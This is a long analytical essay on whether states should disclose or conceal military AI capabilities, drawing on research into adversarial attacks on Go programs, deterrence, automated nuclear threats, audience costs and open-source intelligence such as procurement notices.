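Many computer security experts distrust this kind of secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. Hall and colleagues apply this tradition to AI. They accept that hiding a design can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it can create false confidence and keep away outsiders who would find and report flaws. Security researchers generally favour telling the developer about a flaw first, and the public only after there has been time to fix it.

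Kerckhoffs's principle works well for ciphers because their users can keep a small key secret and change it if the enemy captures a machine. A trained model has no obvious equivalent of that key. Hall and colleagues point out that an AI system's behavior is inseparable from its training data, which the developer may need to keep private. They also see no good parallel in computer security for a system that becomes less useful just because people know exactly how it works.

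Their paper is about AI in general, so a defence ministry should test its argument before adopting it. One premise is that friendly researchers will find flaws before enemies do. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before them. Exposing them took a deliberate search. With a weapon, the people most motivated to search may work for the enemy, and they will not report what they find. A ministry can instead hire its own attackers and give them the weights in private. It would probably get fewer ideas that way, and the officials who bought the weapon may not welcome bad news.

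Openness also helps only if the developer can fix what people find. The full version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only when people study it and developers repair it promptly. A ministry could send new software to a drone overnight, but a lasting repair is much harder. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs. One was extra training on the ring trick, after which KataGo never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then retrained the attacker, using only 8% of the computation the defence had needed, and it won 92% of games with a slight variation on the trick. Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different network design, did not solve the problem either.

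Hardened image models have similar weaknesses, and they are also worse at their ordinary work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such models published up to 2024. Those tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, averaged 47% accuracy under attack. Across four benchmarks, even the most robust models were 4 to 21 percentage points less accurate on normal images than the best ordinary models of their time. For an interceptor, a loss like that could let more drones through even when nobody is trying to trick it.

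The defender must also find out that an attack has happened. KataGo typically predicted victory with over 99% confidence for most of the games it lost, often until one move before the capture, so its confidence gave little warning. If a drone overlooks a disguised truck, its operators may never know the truck was there. An interceptor's operators will notice if it misses an incoming drone, but they may blame bad luck. An enemy with a reliable trick also has reason to save it for an important operation, much as cyber agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret.

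Kerckhoffs's advice, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, is still a good rule for designing weapons. A ministry should expect the enemy to capture a drone eventually, and it should not buy one that would then become useless. But this does not mean the ministry should publish the drone's AI model before then. If it cannot be sure of fixing a flaw or noticing an attack, even a year of secrecy may be valuable.

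### Publishing the weather limits of a target-recognition system

Suppose the ministry also has patrol drones that identify military vehicles. In clear weather they find 90% of military vehicles and wrongly mark 1% of civilian ones as military. In fog, which covers the border one day in five, they find only 40% and wrongly mark 10%. (The figures are invented.) The ministry could publish the averages, 80% and 2.8%, or it could publish the results for each kind of weather, with a rule that operators must switch the system off when visibility falls below one kilometre.

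Lawyers need the detailed version because the 2.8% average doesn't show a tenfold rise in mistakes about civilians. A lawyer who saw only the average might approve the system for use in any weather. An ally whose troops rely on the drones to warn of an ambush also needs to know that the troops should bring a radar on foggy days.

An enemy learns little from the averages, but it can use the visibility limit to decide when to move its trucks. The limit helps the enemy less than it first appears, because any competent officer would already guess that fog interferes with cameras. Still, without knowing the limit, the enemy might have waited for visibility below 300 metres, which happens one day in twenty, whereas now it can move one day in five, or four times as often. A radar that covered the road in fog would make this gain much smaller, so the ministry would do well to install one before publishing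 the limit.

A rival with no plans to attack may find the same rule reassuring, because the drones should not pick targets among the rival's border traffic on the days when the drones make the most mistakes.

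## Revealing strength to deter a rival

A ministry that publishes the weather limits of its drones to look careful may also want to look strong. Suppose it invites foreign officers to watch its interceptors bring down 46 of 50 attacking drones. A neighbour planning a raid might abandon it because it would need far more drones than it has. A neighbour that fears an invasion would see that its means of striking back had become much less effective. The same demonstration can therefore deter an aggressor and alarm a state that has no wish to attack.

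A single demonstration can both reassure a rival about a state's intentions and deter it by showing what the state can do, if the weapon is useful only for defence, such as an interceptor on a fixed launcher. But a demonstration can also weaken deterrence by exposing the weapon's limits. If a rival's visiting officers see the crew struggle when more than ten drones come at once, they learn how to defeat the system.

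### When a secret weapon is worth revealing

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets have kept it secret. The real Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help it retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) notes that Moscow also kept Perimeter secret for some time.

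*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their military value once the adversary knows how they work. A new tank, by contrast, is still useful after the enemy hears about it. Press reports allege that the United States can disable North Korean missiles before launch by exploiting flaws in their electronics. If so, North Korea could repair those flaws once it understood them. The United States could announce that it can stop the missiles without explaining how, but North Korea might not believe it.

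In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal such a capability when they can duplicate it by other means and when the adversary would have difficulty developing countermeasures.

Some invented numbers illustrate why these conditions matter. Suppose the ministry sees a 10% chance of war over the next decade. Its loss in a war would be 100 if its secret weapon still worked and 160 if the enemy had countered it. Keeping the secret gives an expected loss of 10. If revealing the weapon cuts the chance of war to 7% and the rival has an even chance of countering it, the expected loss falls to 9.1. If the rival is certain to counter it, the expected loss rises to 11.2, so the ministry should keep the secret. If the ministry has a replacement that limits the extra loss to 20, revealing the weapon is worthwhile even then, with an expected loss of 8.4. But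 if revealing it frightens the rival and raises the chance of war to 11%, the expected loss is at least 11, so revealing is a mistake even if the rival never finds a countermeasure.

Much earlier scholarship held that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long think a long peacetime competition can give them more reason to do so. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that states in such competitions are partly trying to impress allies and potential allies, who tend to side with the likely winner. Green and Long support their argument with several American decisions from the Cold War.

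| American capability | How easily the Soviets could counter it | What the United States did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Soviet missile submarines, 1960s | They could make submarines quieter | Kept it secret | A spy ring exposed it, and the United States needed years to recover part of it |
| CANOPY WING, said to disrupt Soviet command systems, early 1980s | Fairly easily | Kept it secret | The Soviets may have fixed the nuclear part in the mid-1980s |
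| Listening to Soviet air-defence radio, 1983 | Slowly and at some expense | Revealed it after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner | The United States exposed Soviet lies about the incident |
| Stealth aircraft, 1980s | Not for years | Showed that stealth worked and apparently spread false details about how | In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet counter-stealth system |

The radio intercepts meet both conditions best, since the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an overhaul. The evidence for CANOPY WING is weaker because it comes from East German intelligence. *Conceal or Reveal?* adds a longer study of Cold War anti-submarine warfare, which, according to its abstract, confirms the two conditions. Holmes describes how Soviet submarines first sailed close to American shores and later stayed in protected waters near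 home. Western tracking had improved by then, but Soviet missiles also had a longer range, so it is hard to tell how much the move was due to what the Soviets knew about American tracking.

Another risk of revealing capabilities is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states, which Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate in *Correspondence*. Copying gives another state the weapon itself, whereas a countermeasure only cancels the advantage. This could matter a good deal for AI, where just knowing that a method works is useful. If the ministry shows that a cheap camera can guide an interceptor, engineers in other countries know which approach to fund, even if they never see the code.

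Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Holmes points out that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s in such secrecy that its army had little chance to learn how to use it. The gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War. The people who operate an AI system also need practice, because they have to learn when not to trust it.

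### Disclosure as a way to make a rival spend

Mahnken, a former Pentagon planner, uses "selective disclosure" to mean revealing a capability to provoke a response from a rival. He suggests that officials ask how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly and at what cost the rival can counter it, and how soon their own side can take the next step.

His main American case is stealth technology. The press reported the first design studies in 1975, and in August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the technology "alters the military balance significantly". Brown's reasons were partly domestic, since the Carter administration was facing criticism during an election campaign for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. Secrecy added perhaps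 10–15% to the cost of its larger successor, the B-2.

After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet Union increased its air-defence budget by 8% a year. Mahnken considers this a success because money spent on radars could not go to offensive weapons. In terms of the security dilemma, it looks more ambiguous. Both countries may be fairly safe if a rival responds to strike drones with interceptors, but not if it builds strike drones of its own, and the state that reveals its drones cannot choose the response.

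Displaying strength can also lead a rival to spend on the wrong threat. The Soviet Union developed two very expensive weapons, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, in response to American plans for fast, high-flying aircraft such as the XB-70 bomber. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft. Its actual bombers flew low, and the new Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping them.

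Some displays were deceptive. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew its few Bison bombers in a way that made the fleet look much larger. Satellite photographs would now make that trick harder. In 1983 and 1984, the United States tested an interceptor meant to hit incoming nuclear warheads. The test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit, but the first three attempts missed by too much. For the fourth, they removed the explosives and illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

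The Pentagon dropped the deception programme partly because its discovery would have damaged the American reputation for technical superiority. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, according to Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington. But they were also reacting to President Reagan's public commitment to it, so Dobrynin's account does not show how much the rigged test contributed.

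### Revealing a capability in a crisis

Mahnken thinks disclosures work better in peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons that brought two states to the edge of war. Jensen and colleagues (2024) are more open to using them in a crisis. Their study for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, uses a formal model of an aggressor and a defender who are unsure of each other's strength and see their competition as zero-sum. They identify three situations in which revealing a secret capability makes sense.

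A much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of applying military pressure. In one of the study's hypothetical cases, China is confronting the Philippines in the South China Sea. If the Philippines underestimates Chinese power, China could display a new weapon rather than send more ships. This works only if the Philippines notices the display and revises its estimate.

When the two sides are about equal, a defender can reveal a capability to make a reckless opponent reconsider. In the study's scenario, China blockades Taiwan because its leaders fear losing power at home and are willing to gamble. Demonstrating the capability might persuade them that war is riskier than they thought. But leaders who gamble for domestic reasons may be the least likely to respond to new facts about the military balance, an objection similar to Mahnken's.

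A state can also reveal a weapon to make up for poor performance in another war. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off more new technology than the United States because Russian forces did badly in Ukraine. But if that is right, a rival should treat some displays as signs of weakness, and those displays will deter less.

The study derives these situations from its model and illustrates them with imagined crises, so it does not show how often such disclosures have worked. Its zero-sum assumption also leaves out rivals motivated mainly by fear. Such a rival might see the new weapon as preparation for an attack, and in a crisis it would have little time to find out otherwise.

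### Displaying military AI

A live demonstration reveals more about software than a photograph does, although the ministry staging it controls the weather, the targets and the number of attempts. Suppose a drone hits its target only one time in five. In ten attempts it has an 89% chance of at least one hit, so the ministry can usually produce an impressive video. If foreign officers chose ten targets themselves, the same drone would have about one chance in ten million of hitting them all. Such a demonstration would be hard to fake, but the officers would learn a lot about which decoys and disguises fail against the drone.

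Holmes recommends revealing what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it. This is easier with a long-range missile than with software that recognises targets. A film of a missile hitting a ship 500 miles away reveals little about the missile's engine, but an enemy who sees a film of a drone ignoring an inflatable truck learns that the decoy doesn't work and can stop buying it.

North Korea has made several claims about AI weapons that outsiders cannot check. In May 2026 it announced tests of missiles with AI, according to UNN's *North Korea announced the testing of an AI-based torpedo system* (2026). In October it announced an AI-assisted hypersonic missile, and then the Zam-2.0, a torpedo that uses AI to detect targets and guide itself. State media reported more than 180 rounds of testing over five years but did not say how often the torpedo had found its target.

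Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system* quotes two South Korean academics on the Zam-2.0. Lim Eul-chul thought AI might help the torpedo tell ships from South Korean and US decoys. Yang Moo-jin doubted that North Korea had solved the more basic problem that fast torpedoes are noisy and so easier to detect. Neither could judge the software from the announcement.

On 9 November North Korea tested another high-speed torpedo, which it plans to deploy in early 2027. The Korea Times' *N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment* (2026) notes that state media gave no specifications, and it attributes the AI claim to the October test. The Straits Times' *North Korea test-fires new high-speed torpedo weapon system* (2026) also links the claim to the earlier test. Yet on 16 November Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that North Korea had boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo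 "last week". The report apparently confused the two tests and so attributed AI to a weapon with no published details.

If North Korea boasted that its software let a torpedo ignore decoys, a rival might respond even if it mostly disbelieved the claim. A navy that saw only a 20% chance that the claim was true might still buy better decoys, because a decoy costs far less than a ship. North Korea would then face better defences whether or not its software worked, and would have more reason to build the weapon it had described.

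Days after the announcement of the hypersonic missile, South Korea tested a hypersonic weapon of its own. The test was probably not a direct reply, since it would have taken more than a few days to prepare. Pyongyang suggested that the South Korean weapon had never reached hypersonic speed. Yang thought Pyongyang was trying to appear ahead in the arms race before a possible summit with President Trump, so Seoul may not have been the main audience for either side.

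Combat makes it harder to exaggerate what a weapon can do. When Ukraine's defence minister announced that a new interceptor had passed combat tests, Russia could compare the claim with the number of its own drones that got through. The Zam-2.0 has not been used against an enemy ship, so a rival cannot check claims about it in the same way.

### How cheap autonomous force affects threats

A rival may believe that a weapon works but doubt that its owner would go to war. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, analyse how autonomous weapons affect this doubt. In their account, a state is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* is above zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it would win and *c* is the cost of war.

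Suppose a disputed island is worth 20 to a strong state, which has an 80% chance of winning a war over it, so the expected gain is 16. If the state would suffer losses of 25 in the war, its threat to fight is a bluff. If drones reduce those losses to 10 because no pilots will die, the threat is real, and moving drones to the coast may be enough to convince a weak opponent. But if the opponent can bomb the state's cities, drones might reduce the losses only to 22, and the threat is still a bluff.

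Sterbenz and Trager expect autonomous weapons to make low-risk signals credible against weak opponents but to change little between equals. To be believed, a state facing an equal would still have to accept a serious risk, for example by stationing soldiers where an attack would kill them. As machines replace people in other roles, willingness to risk lives may become an even stronger signal.

Greater credibility does not necessarily bring peace. Strong states may start making threats over issues that were not previously worth a war. With fewer costly signals available, they may also rely more on their reputation for following through, which gives them a reason to fight when a threat fails. Sterbenz and Trager's argument is theoretical, but it implies that a display of cheap autonomous force could convince a weak neighbour that an attack had become more likely, regardless of what the ministry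 intended.

### Automated nuclear threats

Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying them out would be close to suicide. A leader could try to solve this by letting a computer decide whether to launch, since a computer will not hesitate. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether this makes a threat more persuasive.

Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European members of NATO if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

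| British participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat, automated compared with human-controlled | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower, with 20% strongly opposed compared with 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39% in both cases | About 9 percentage points lower |

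The second public experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Credibility still increased with this milder wording, but the effect on willingness to defy Russia was less certain. The members of parliament read both versions in random order, because there were too few of them to divide into groups.

Oddly, automation made the politicians more cautious without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

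Automation also had drawbacks for the country making the threat. In the first public experiment, it raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, although the members of parliament showed no such effect. Compared with an explicit threat under human control, it did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat or support for military spending. But *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that it increased both compared with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. A government that moved from vague warnings to an automated threat might therefore frighten its rival into arming.

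The experiments tell participants that the system exists and is switched on, so they don't test the hardest part of disclosure, which is proving this to a rival. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to do so, because it would be unlikely to share the program's source code and would have an incentive to bluff. They think a reasonable suspicion that the system exists might still make some leaders back down. They call the effects they found, which were 9 to 13 points, "meaningful but modest".

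They also warn strongly against building such systems, which could malfunction or be hacked. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A fully automated system would have no officer to make that judgment. A government that only pretended to have such a system would avoid that danger, but its rival might believe the claim and automate its own weapons in response.

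## Regime type, audience costs and belief in disclosures

A rival might believe an automated threat because nobody can easily call it off. Voters may also make a democratic leader's word believable, though less strongly, because a leader who breaks a public promise risks losing the next election. If so, a democracy that promises restraint in its use of military AI should calm its rivals more than a dictatorship making the same promise.

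### Why a rival might believe a democracy

Audience costs are the political damage leaders suffer, at home or abroad, when they fail to carry out a public threat or promise. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. In the model, backing down does a leader more political damage the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

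Suppose a leader values a war over a border district at −5 and backing down at 0, so a threat to fight is a bluff. If voters would punish a retreat enough to lower the value of backing down to −8, the leader would rather fight. A leader who values the war at −15 would still back down, so threatening war would be a serious risk. The rival therefore has some reason to believe leaders who make the threat.

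The same reasoning could apply to a promise of restraint. Suppose the ministry with the interceptors promises that a person will approve every launch. If the government would gain 5 by dropping this rule in a crisis but lose 8 when voters punished it, it should keep the rule. But the promise must be clear enough for people to tell when it has been broken, citizens must notice the breach and punish it, and the rival must know that they would.

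*Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) adds opposition parties to the argument. They compete with the government for votes, so they have a reason to speak up when it exaggerates public support for a war. When they agree with the government, they confirm that it means what it says. An opposition legislator who had read the secret launch rules and agreed that a person approves each launch would probably be more credible than the minister.

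Schultz tested this view against the older idea that elections mainly make war riskier for leaders. The older idea implies that states should doubt a democracy's threats and resist them more often. But in disputes from 1816 to 1980, states were less likely to respond with force when the challenger was a democracy. The difference was about as large as the difference between facing a minor power and a major one.

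Democracies might simply choose targets that are unlikely to resist, although Schultz tentatively ruled this out. The quality of the data is a bigger worry. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, cite a review of several prominent statistical studies, including a later one by Schultz. The review found that in a large share of the disputes in the studies' databases, leaders had made no threat of the relevant kind.

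### Do citizens punish leaders for breaking their word?

In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz studied audience costs using invented crises. Some survey participants read about a leader who threatened force and then backed down, while others read about a leader who stayed out from the start. Tomz also varied details such as the foreign country's strength and motives. Participants disapproved more of the leader who made an empty threat, whatever policy they favoured, and the effect was larger if the leader also made a show of force. They complained of inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports that the experiment was repeated in several countries, with a strong effect among 2,004 Brazilians.

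Bluffing is sometimes a good strategy, so it is not obvious why voters should mind when a bluff fails. One explanation is that they take the failure as a sign of incompetence, but Schultz points out that they could think just as badly of a leader who never made the threat.

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They found no clear case of a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through, which would be the most convincing evidence.

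In April 1980, President Carter warned Iran that military action would be the only step left if new sanctions did not free the American hostages. A week later he launched a rescue mission, which failed, and no military attack on Iran followed. The public was unhappy with Carter, but 65% thought the United States should have attempted the rescue earlier. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter's actions had fallen short of his threats, although pollsters had not asked about this. Americans seem to have wanted a tougher policy regardless of what Carter had said.

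Defenders of audience cost theory reply that leaders avoid making threats that voters would punish them for abandoning, so historians rarely see the punishment. That may be true, but leaders sometimes back down, and the theory should at least explain what happens to those leaders.

Leaders also tend to avoid promises that would trap them. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises that found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Most of the warnings were vague about what would happen and when. A promise to keep "meaningful" human control over weapons is similarly vague unless it specifies, for example, how many seconds the operator has to stop a launch.

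Even a leader who has made a clear promise can claim that circumstances have changed. In an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, audience costs were much smaller when a president pointed to new information that made backing down sensible. A defence ministry could say that the enemy had removed its human operators first, and voters would have trouble checking the claim.

### Do rivals expect democracies to pay more?

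Jessica Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that many dictators also have to answer to party officials, generals or other powerful people who could remove them. This makes their threats credible if those people can organise against the leader and dislike seeing the leader back down, and if foreigners can see that the leader risks removal.

Weeks found that democracies signalled resolve no better than most types of autocracy, but better than regimes in which one ruler can stop other powerful people from organising, including certain monarchies. New democracies and unstable autocracies also signalled poorly, because outsiders could not tell whether the leader was in danger of removal.

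In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) studied expectations in the threatened country. In October 2025, 1,404 Americans read about a country, described as either a democracy or a dictatorship, that wanted the United States to remove a military base from a neighbouring state. The country's leader either made no threat or threatened to remove the base by force, and in the end took no action. Participants then judged whether the people of that country would approve of their leader.

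| Type of country making the threat | Fall in expected approval after an empty threat | Rise in the share who thought an attack likely after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 27.1 points | 21.8 points |
| Dictatorship | 30.0 points | 23.7 points |

The differences between the two types of country were not statistically significant. With about 350 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a small democratic advantage, but it provides no evidence of a large one.

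The participants were ordinary Americans who had just read a clear account of the crisis, whereas a real government has to pick out the important statements from many others and understand how another country's politics works. Snyder and Borghard cite research on a 1959 meeting of China's Politburo, which found that Mao took criticism in the Indian media as a sign that the Indian government supported Tibetan rebels. A leader who thinks this way will not expect a free press to hold a government to its promises. Mao may still have paid some attention to Indian politics, since a Chinese military historian says he thought Nehru was using the border dispute to distract the public from problems at home.

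Most of this research concerns threats, and Snyder and Borghard note that the theory generally treats promises differently. Yoder's point that voters are less likely to punish a leader for abandoning a concession also applies here.

### Would voters punish a broken promise about military AI?

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, the United States and several European states. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was slightly below at 3.89.

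A government would therefore probably get more public support for promising to keep a person in charge of killing than for promising not to use AI to suggest targets. But few of these publics seem opposed enough to autonomous weapons that breaking such a promise would do a government much political harm.

People who favoured a strong military were more supportive of military AI. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were too. More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. One explanation Jungherr and colleagues offer is that some people fear AI because it is powerful, and so want their own armed forces to have it. If this is right, voters may be most forgiving of a broken promise when they feel threatened by the rival it was meant to reassure.

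*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Chinese participants were the most supportive of autonomous weapons, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Information about the risks of targeting affected opinion similarly in all four countries. A government that broke a promise about its autonomous drones might therefore have more to fear from voters if the drones hit a bus than if they shot down other drones.

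Neither survey asked how people would react to a broken promise. Evidence from Carter's presidency and similar cases suggests that voters would judge the policy and its results more than the inconsistency. Voters would probably forgive a government that let its interceptors fire without approval and saved a city, and its rival should expect this.

Voters also have to learn about the breach. An interceptor launch looks the same to a bystander whether an officer or the software approved it. In the earlier example, the government would gain 5 by dropping the rule and lose 8 if exposed. It should keep its promise only if it sees more than a 62.5% chance of exposure. If it puts that chance at 20%, the expected loss is only 1.6.

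Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs depend on a free press, because without one the public can't reliably learn that a policy has failed. But a free press may not help much if the launch records are secret. An opposition legislator might see them but have no legal right to discuss them in public. For this kind of promise, the rival should probably care more about who can see the launch records and speak freely about them than about whether the state holds elections.

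### When open societies send conflicting messages

Opposition parties and a free press can make a government more believable, but they can also confuse a rival. Finel and Lord examined seven crises between 1812 and 1969 in which neither side wanted war, although war broke out in four of them. They concluded that transparency often made matters worse, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*. The effect of transparency on the outbreak of the First World War was unclear, and in one other crisis a lack of transparency seems to have helped ease tensions.

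Before the 1967 war, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics through the press. Reports emphasised the most belligerent Israeli leaders and also showed that the public was divided about how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. Finel and Lord argue that he had so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed.

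Selective reporting can mislead a rival even if every report is accurate. Suppose that in a legislature of ten, seven members want restraint and three want to use autonomous weapons freely. If newspapers quote all three supporters of free use but only two of the others, a foreign reader will find that 60% of the quoted legislators support free use, although only 30% of the legislature does.

Britain and France had a similar problem in the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when they nearly went to war over territory on the upper Nile. Newspapers in both countries gave more attention to belligerent statements than to conciliatory ones, while the leaders kept talking in secret. France eventually backed down.

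Schultz uses Fashoda as an example of audience costs because the British government published its uncompromising letters to France, which made retreat harder. Snyder and Borghard reply that the British public was already furious and wanted strong action before the letters appeared. The episode shows that openness can clarify a government's position but also make compromise harder.

Saddam Hussein's misjudgement of the United States in 1991 is harder to fit with Schultz's argument. Lord writes in *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?* that Saddam saw fairly weak support in Congress and among the public for driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and boasted that the Americans were unwilling to fight a costly war. Schultz also treats a divided legislature as a sign of weaker resolve, but President Bush fought anyway.

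One case does not refute a statistical pattern, and the two bodies of research measure slightly different things. Schultz compared how states responded to challengers across many disputes. Finel and Lord studied crises that had already begun, so their cases could not include crises that openness had prevented. Lord still thinks transparency is good for international politics on balance.

With military AI, a rival has to interpret statements from companies as well as from governments. Jungherr and colleagues mention a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to restrict how the military used its models. A rival could conclude that the American military was trying to escape limits on AI. It could also be somewhat reassured to see a company openly resist its own government. The better conclusion depends on whether the company can enforce its restrictions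 and whether the military can buy a similar model elsewhere.

Official and private statements can differ without anyone lying. A ministry's promise of human approval and its supplier's advertisement of full autonomy can both be accurate, and a legislator may want to fund a fully autonomous version next year. Together, these statements give a rival a better picture than the ministry's promise alone, but only if the rival understands who controls current policy and who hopes to change it. Officials from a country where one office approves every public statement may suspect a coordinated deception.

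### Why closed states stay silent

Leaders of closed states avoid much of this confusion by saying less, often for domestic reasons. Public information about a government's performance helps dissatisfied citizens discover that others share their complaints, which makes mass protest more likely. Collecting and publishing this information also costs money, and leaders who face little public pressure have less reason to pay for it.

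Information about military AI could be dangerous to a regime in a similar way. Test results might reveal that the army spent a fortune on drones that do not work, or that a well-connected supplier lied about them. The leader's opponents could use this even if foreign engineers learned nothing from it. Soviet generals feared foreign inspectors for a similar reason in the 1980s.

Secrecy makes it harder for autocrats to use the audience costs that Weeks describes. Party officials can punish a leader for breaking a promise about autonomous weapons only if they find out. The leader may therefore have to choose between a promise that foreigners believe and secrecy that protects the regime.

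A rival trying to interpret a state's silence should consider what that state normally does. Suppose the rival starts with a 30% belief that the state is hostile. The following percentages are invented to show how the same behaviour can mean different things in an open and a closed state.

| What the rival observes | Chance if the state is hostile | Chance if it is benign | Belief that it is hostile afterwards |
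|---|---|---|---|
| A closed state says nothing | 98% | 93% | 31% |
| A closed state publishes its launch rules | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| An open state stops publishing its launch rules | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| An open state keeps publishing them | 60% | 90% | 22% |

Silence from the closed state hardly changes the rival's opinion, because nearly all closed states are silent. But if officials in an open country judge that silence by their own country's habits, they may mistake mostly routine secrecy for hostility and put the chance of hostility at 63% when it should be 31%.

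An open state that suddenly stops disclosing gives more cause for concern, but it may be acting out of fear rather than hostility. Lord suggests that transparency may be more a result of peace than a cause of it, and that governments could become more secretive if the world grew more dangerous. If 30% of benign open states, instead of 10%, would stop publishing their launch rules in a crisis, a rival that sees a state stop should raise its estimate of the chance that the state is hostile only to 36%.

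A closed state has the most to gain from publishing unusual disclosures, but only while hostile states are less willing to copy them. Launch rules alone are easy to copy, so a closed state would need to offer something outsiders could verify without relying on its press or legislature.

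## What outsiders can learn without a state's consent

Outsiders can check some of a closed state's claims without its help. They photograph its bases from space, take apart its drones and read its army's procurement notices. What they learn this way is involuntary transparency. It overlaps with the unilateral monitoring that other states' intelligence services do, but journalists, companies and hobbyists can also gather this information, and they often publish it.

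### What each source can establish

The table sets out the main sources of this knowledge about military AI. The last two columns are partly a judgement.

| Source | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellite images | The number and position of launchers, ships and buildings | What software they run |
| Recovered drones | Chips, cameras and antennas, and sometimes stored data | How well the software works, and whether other drones run the same version |
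| Battlefield video | That a weapon hit something at least once | The failed attempts, and who or what chose the target |
| Procurement notices | What a military unit wanted, and by when | Whether anyone built it |
| Patents and papers | Which methods engineers understand | Whether the army uses them |
| Job advertisements | Which skills an organisation is short of | Which project the recruits will join |
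| Company announcements | What a supplier wants buyers to believe | The settings and rules its customers use |
| Leaks | Secret rules or test results, if the documents are genuine | What the leaker held back |

Satellites are good for counting military equipment. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, the company Vantor can make out objects the size of a cutting board, return to an important site 15 times a day and deliver pictures in as little as 15 minutes. A neighbour could use such pictures to count the ministry's interceptor launchers and notice if trucks moved them towards the border, but it would learn nothing about the launchers' software.

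Clues that reveal little on their own can be useful together. Suppose a company advertises for engineers who can run image recognition on very small computers, one of its researchers publishes a paper on spotting vehicles in fog, and a satellite later photographs a new test range beside its factory. An analyst still could not say that the company was building an attack drone, but would know where to look next.

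### China's military shopping list

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the largest recent study of procurement notices. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text.

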